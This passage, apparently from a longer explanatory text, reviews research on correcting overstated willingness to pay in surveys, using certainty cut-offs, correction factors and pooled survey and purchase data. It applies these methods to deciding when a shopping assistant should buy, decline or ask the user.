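2. People who say yes rate how sure they are, either by picking "probably sure" or "definitely sure" or on a ten-point scale.
3. The researcher sets a cut-off and counts any yes below it as a no.

Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, explain why asking people how certain they are might work. People are sure they would buy something that costs far less than it is worth to them, and they become less sure as the price approaches that value. So an unsure yes tends to come from someone who is being asked to pay close to the most they would pay, or slightly more.

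Blumenschein and colleagues (2008) tested the method with a diabetes management programme. They asked some people whether they would buy it and offered others the chance to buy it. The two groups' willingness to pay matched when the researchers counted only "definitely sure" answers as a yes. Among the remaining answers, a higher price did not significantly reduce the chance of a yes. A "probably sure" yes was therefore weak evidence that the person would pay that price. Loomis (2014) reports in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys* that cheap talk was less successful in this experiment.

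Recoding can only correct predictions that are too high. In three experiments, researchers offered people chocolates, sunglasses or a cholesterol programme, first hypothetically and then for real. None of the 212 people who had said no went on to buy, so those answers needed no correction. But recoding could not have helped with the chlamydia tests described earlier, which more people took than the survey had predicted.

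### Where to put the cut-off

Champ and colleagues (1997) and Champ and Bishop (2001) found that hypothetical donations matched real ones when they counted only people who rated their certainty at least 8 out of 10. Poe and colleagues (2002) got the best match with a cut-off of 7 or 8. But the best cut-off was near 10 in all three of Blomquist and colleagues' experiments, which covered programmes for diabetes, asthma and cholesterol. If a user says yes to a $90 surcharge for the quiet dishwasher with a certainty of 8, an assistant would buy it using a cut-off of 8 but not using one near 10.

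Blomquist and colleagues also describe a way to let the cut-off vary with the price. They used 118 people who had said yes and then faced the real choice, and estimated:

z = −4.635 + 0.530 · certainty + 1.869 · share of people who said yes at that price

The probability of a real purchase is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. For the diabetes programme at $80, where the share was 17%, the formula gives:

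| Certainty | Probability of a real purchase |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 10 | 84% |

The cut-off is a certainty of 8.15, where the probability passes 50%. At a price that half of people accept, it is 7.0. An assistant could use the probabilities directly, for example by buying at 84% and asking the user at 47%. But 99 of the 118 people were choosing chocolates or sunglasses, so these numbers may not apply to other goods.

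Loomis counts ten estimates in which researchers could compare recoded answers with real payments. Recoding eliminated the bias in six, reduced it in two and over-corrected in two. He warns that many of the real payments were donations, which can understate what people are willing to pay, so some of the apparent successes may also be over-corrections. Champ, Moore and Bishop (2009) advise researchers who don't know the right cut-off to report results for several. That works for a policy report, but an assistant has to make a single decision about whether to buy the dishwasher.

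Correction is also difficult in choice experiments, because someone who is unsure whether they prefer the quiet dishwasher or the standard one may find them about equally good. Changing their answer to "neither" would assume that they would rather have no dishwasher. Haghani and colleagues describe a flood protection study by Dekker and colleagues (2016) in which allowing for uncertainty raised willingness to pay, although researchers usually want the method to lower it. They also report Bobinac's (2019) warning that irrelevant information can influence people's certainty scores.

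### Combining a warning with a follow-up

Because a warning comes before the answer and a certainty question after it, researchers can use both. In the Sydney driving study, certainty was a better sign of accuracy among drivers who had read the warning. Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, compared three common methods, alone and together, in a survey on the value of higher education. Counting only "definitely sure" answers gave results closest to those from a cut-off of 8 on the numerical certainty scale, whereas Blomquist and colleagues found that "definitely sure" corresponded to a score near 10. A developer therefore can't assume that "definitely sure" matches the same score in every setting.

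In two other surveys, the follow-up question about certainty lowered stated values more than the cheap-talk warning did. Samnaliev, Stevens and More asked people what they would pay for public lands. Cheap talk did not lower the amounts, while recoding answers by certainty on a ten-point scale roughly halved them. Offering "not sure" as an answer had no such effect and made the responses more variable. *Contingent valuation responses and hypothetical bias*, a study in Chiang Mai, Thailand, likewise found that a certainty cut-off of 8 lowered stated values and cheap talk did not. A pledge that respondents could take after answering also lowered stated values.

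Loomis cautions that combining too many methods can push stated values below what people would really pay. Penn's estimates, described in the previous section, imply that cheap talk multiplies the bias ratio by about 0.79 and a certainty follow-up by 0.50. If the two effects were independent, using both would reduce a ratio of 1.96 to 0.78. The user would then lose about 5% of the surplus under the cost formula for evenly spread prices, which is far less than the loss from the original overstatement but more than the loss with the follow-up alone.

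### Dividing by an average factor

A simpler correction is to divide every answer by the average bias ratio. To find that ratio, Fox and colleagues (1998) proposed inviting some survey respondents to a laboratory, where they would state a value for the same good and then face a real payment. The researcher would then apply the laboratory ratio to the whole survey. Loomis notes Fox and colleagues' warning that a ratio measured with goods a laboratory can hand over might not apply to public goods.

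A correction factor estimated for the right good can still be wrong for every user. Suppose quiet is worth $60 to everyone, but half of users state $60 (a ratio of 1) and half state $180 (a ratio of 3). The average ratio is 2, and dividing by it gives $30 for the first group and $90 for the second. The table uses the cost formula and shows losses in units of the surplus that a correct profile would earn.

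| | Accurate half | Exaggerating half | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated value | $60 | $180 | |
| Loss without correction | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Value after dividing by 2 | $30 | $90 | |
| Loss after dividing by 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value after dividing by 2.5 | $24 | $72 | |
| Loss after dividing by 2.5 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Dividing the answers by 2 reduces the average loss from 2 units to 0.25, so users keep three quarters of the surplus on average. Without the correction, they would on average be better off with no assistant. But the half of users who answered accurately lose a quarter of their surplus under the correction, when they would otherwise have lost nothing.

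The average ratio isn't even the best divisor. Because large overstatements cost so much more than understatements, the average loss is smallest when the developer divides by:

Best divisor = average k + (variance of k / average k)

Here that is 2 + 1/2, or 2.5. This lowers the average loss a little further, but only by taking more from the accurate users.

Dividing every answer by the same number can't correct for users who exaggerate by different amounts, because each stated value is the real value multiplied by that user's own bias ratio, and both are unknown. A user who states $180 may value quiet at $60 and exaggerate by a factor of three, or may really value it at $180. Dividing by 2 gives $90 in both cases, which is wrong for both. Telling these users apart requires further evidence about each one, such as a purchase or a refusal at a known price.

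### Estimating from answers and purchases together

Transport researchers have long fitted one model to survey choices and real choices at the same time. In the notation used for the dishwashers, the utilities that enter the logit formula are:

Survey: μₛ · (aₛ + w₁·x₁ + … + wₚ·price)

Purchases: μᵣ · (aᵣ + w₁·x₁ + … + wₚ·price)

The feature weights w are the same in both lines. The scale terms μₛ and μᵣ differ because people may follow their weights more closely in one setting than in the other. The constants aₛ and aᵣ also differ, and capture how willing people are to buy anything. Researchers can estimate only the ratio of the two scales from the data, so they usually set one scale to 1.

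Separate scales matter because a model fitted to one source can only estimate the scale multiplied by each weight. Here are survey estimates for the quiet dishwasher and two possible sets of estimates from purchases:

| | Survey | Purchases, case A | Purchases, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quietness | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Each dollar of price | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Willingness to pay for quiet | $120 | $120 | $60 |

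In case A, both survey numbers are three times the purchase numbers. The relative weights are the same and people just choose more consistently in the survey, so the developer can safely pool the data. In case B, the survey exaggerates quietness relative to price, so no single scale can reconcile the two sources. A model with shared weights would give a value between $60 and $120, and closer to $120 if the user had answered 20 questions but bought only two appliances. Before pooling, a developer should check whether the relative weights match, and estimate separate weights for features where they don't.

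Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, who developed an early version of the method for travel between cities, list four problems with records of real choices. The records contain nothing about services that don't exist yet, and researchers may not know which options a traveller considered. Some features are measured with error, and others barely vary or always occur together. If every quiet dishwasher a user has looked at was also the most energy-efficient, their purchase history can't show which feature they were paying for. A questionnaire can separate the two features by describing a quiet machine that wastes energy.

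Surveys can measure the relative weights of features correctly and still be wrong about how often people buy. Real choices are better evidence of that, so Buckell and Hess (2019), in *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, used real-world tobacco data to correct the scale and constants in a survey model. The correction changed the model's forecasts substantially.

A user's answers are not independent evidence, since they come from the same person, often in one sitting. *Combining RP and SP data* points out that a popular shortcut for joint estimation ignores this. An assistant that also ignored it would be too confident in the answers to a long questionnaire.

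Developers can also build the questions around a real purchase. In a method by Train and Wilson (2008), the researcher takes something the person chose, makes it worse or improves an alternative, and asks whether they would still choose it. An assistant could ask, "You bought this coffee for $9. Would you have bought it at $11?" Haghani and colleagues describe a test by Chiu and Guevara (2019) on commuting. Ordinary survey questions underestimated the value of time, but questions built on real trips gave values statistically indistinguishable from those implied by real choices.

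### Choosing questions that predict paid choices

If some questions predict behaviour better than others, a developer can test many and keep the best. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) did this in *The Preference Survey Module* for six preferences: risk taking, patience, trust, altruism, returning favours and punishing unfairness.

Falk and colleagues invited 409 students at the University of Bonn to two sessions a week apart. For each preference, the students made paid choices in one session and answered unpaid questions in the other, to make them less likely to match their answers to their choices. The researchers tried about 30 questions per preference and, for each possible number of questions, found the combination that best explained the paid choices. They then compared these combinations using statistics that penalise extra questions, and checked the predictions on students whose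 data they had not used to fit the model. Two questions per preference worked best.

The table shows correlations with the paid choices. The third column comes from 44 students who did the paid experiments twice, and the last from 80 students in an earlier trial.

| Preference | Two unpaid questions | Repeating the paid experiment | Two questions, separate students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
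| Patience | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Trust | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Altruism | 0.42 | 0.42 | Not tested |
| Returning favours | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.37 | 0.44 | Not tested |

Falk and colleagues argue that it is unfair to expect correlations near 1, because even paid choices only moderately predicted the same choices a week later. The questions did well by that standard. But 44 students are too few for a precise benchmark, and the correlation for trust fell by more than half in the separate group of students. Some drop is normal, because picking the best of many questions means picking some that did well by luck.

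A high correlation doesn't rule out hypothetical bias either, because it would be just as high if everyone overstated by the same factor. The researcher still needs the paid choices to convert answers into realistic amounts.

For most of the preferences, one of the two chosen questions was an unpaid version of the paid task and the other was a general self-rating, such as how willing the person is to take risks. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Unpaid versions of the task again predicted paid choices better than self-ratings did. The best self-rating varied by country, but it made little difference which one the researchers added to the unpaid task.

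Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, are more critical of self-ratings. In their data on about 13,000 people, self-ratings correlated with paid choices on average about two thirds as strongly as Falk and colleagues had found. Self-rated risk tolerance was more closely related to paid generosity than to paid risk taking, although Kosfeld and colleagues found no such mismatches in their data. Chapman and colleagues also show mathematically that even a question with a correlation of 0.9 can mislead. For example, if a self-rating of risk tolerance partly reflected confidence, it would predict anything that depends on confidence, even outcomes unrelated to willingness to take risks.

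For a profile, "Would you pay $30 more for a room you can cancel?" is therefore a safer question than "How cautious are you, from 0 to 10?" Self-ratings may still be useful for broader habits. In Kosfeld and colleagues' study, they predicted differences between people in behaviour such as smoking and investing better than paid choices did. However, participants reported that behaviour themselves, so part of the link could come from people describing themselves consistently.

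### Buy, decline or ask

An assistant can treat an answer as a starting point and ask the user when the answer leaves real doubt. Suppose a user says a feature is worth $40, and the developer believes the bias ratio for this kind of feature is between 1 and 2. The real value would then be between $20 and $40. The assistant should buy the feature if it costs less than $20, decline if it costs more than $40, and consider asking if the price is in between.

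Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how close the decision is. If every value from $20 to $40 is equally likely, the average saving from asking is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong multiplied by the average loss when it is:

| Price | Best guess | Chance of error | Average loss if wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | Buy | 10% | $1.00 | $0.10 |
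| $25 | Buy | 25% | $2.50 | $0.63 |
| $30 | Either | 50% | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| $35 | Decline | 25% | $2.50 | $0.63 |
| $38 | Decline | 10% | $1.00 | $0.10 |

If answering takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention, the assistant should ask only when the price is between about $24.50 and $35.50. When a mistake is hard to undo, as with a non-refundable flight or a medical record, it should ask much more often.

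Each reply narrows the range of prices the assistant needs to ask about. If the user accepts the feature at $30, it is probably worth at least $30 to them, so the assistant can buy below that price and ask only between $30 and $40. If the user refuses, the assistant can decline above $30 and ask only between $20 and $30. People sometimes contradict themselves, so one reply should shift the assistant's estimate rather than set a permanent limit.

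The rule depends on the assumed range. If the user's ratio were 3, the feature would be worth $13.33, and an assistant that bought it for $19 without asking would leave the user $5.67 worse off. For time savings, where the ratio may be below 1, the range should extend above the stated value. A new assistant should therefore start with a wide range and narrow it as it observes real choices. None of the studies cited here tested such a rule in a shopping assistant, so its benefits are an inference from the arithmetic.

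### Learning from the wrong choices

Even a few choices can help an assistant predict what a user will choose later. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two well-chosen lottery choices predicted later ones about as well as written instructions did. But some users will make too few relevant choices for the assistant to learn much. A user may buy one dishwasher in ten years, and their coffee purchases are a poor guide to how much they exaggerate their concern about a dishwasher's noise. For rare purchases, showing the user the alternatives and their prices is safer than relying on a correction to their answers.

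The assistant also influences the choices it learns from. If it buys everything under $20 without asking, counting those purchases as evidence would only confirm its existing estimate of what the user wants, because the assistant made the decisions. If it silently declines everything above $40, it will never learn that the user would have paid $50. To avoid this, it could learn only from choices in which the user saw the alternatives, and occasionally ask about an offer it would normally accept or decline on its own.

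Users may also tire of questions and approve everything. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that a feature is worth its price and that it isn't. If the user reads every request carefully, an approval settles the matter. If they approve half of all requests without reading them and judge the rest correctly, an approval raises the probability that the feature is worth its price only to 67%:

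1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

If they approve 90% without reading, it rises only to 53%. A refusal is strong evidence in both cases, because this user never refuses without reading. The assistant should give more weight to refusals, returns and cancellations than to approvals. It can also vary which dishwasher it lists first. A user who always picks the top one, whether it costs $600 or $690, is probably not comparing them.
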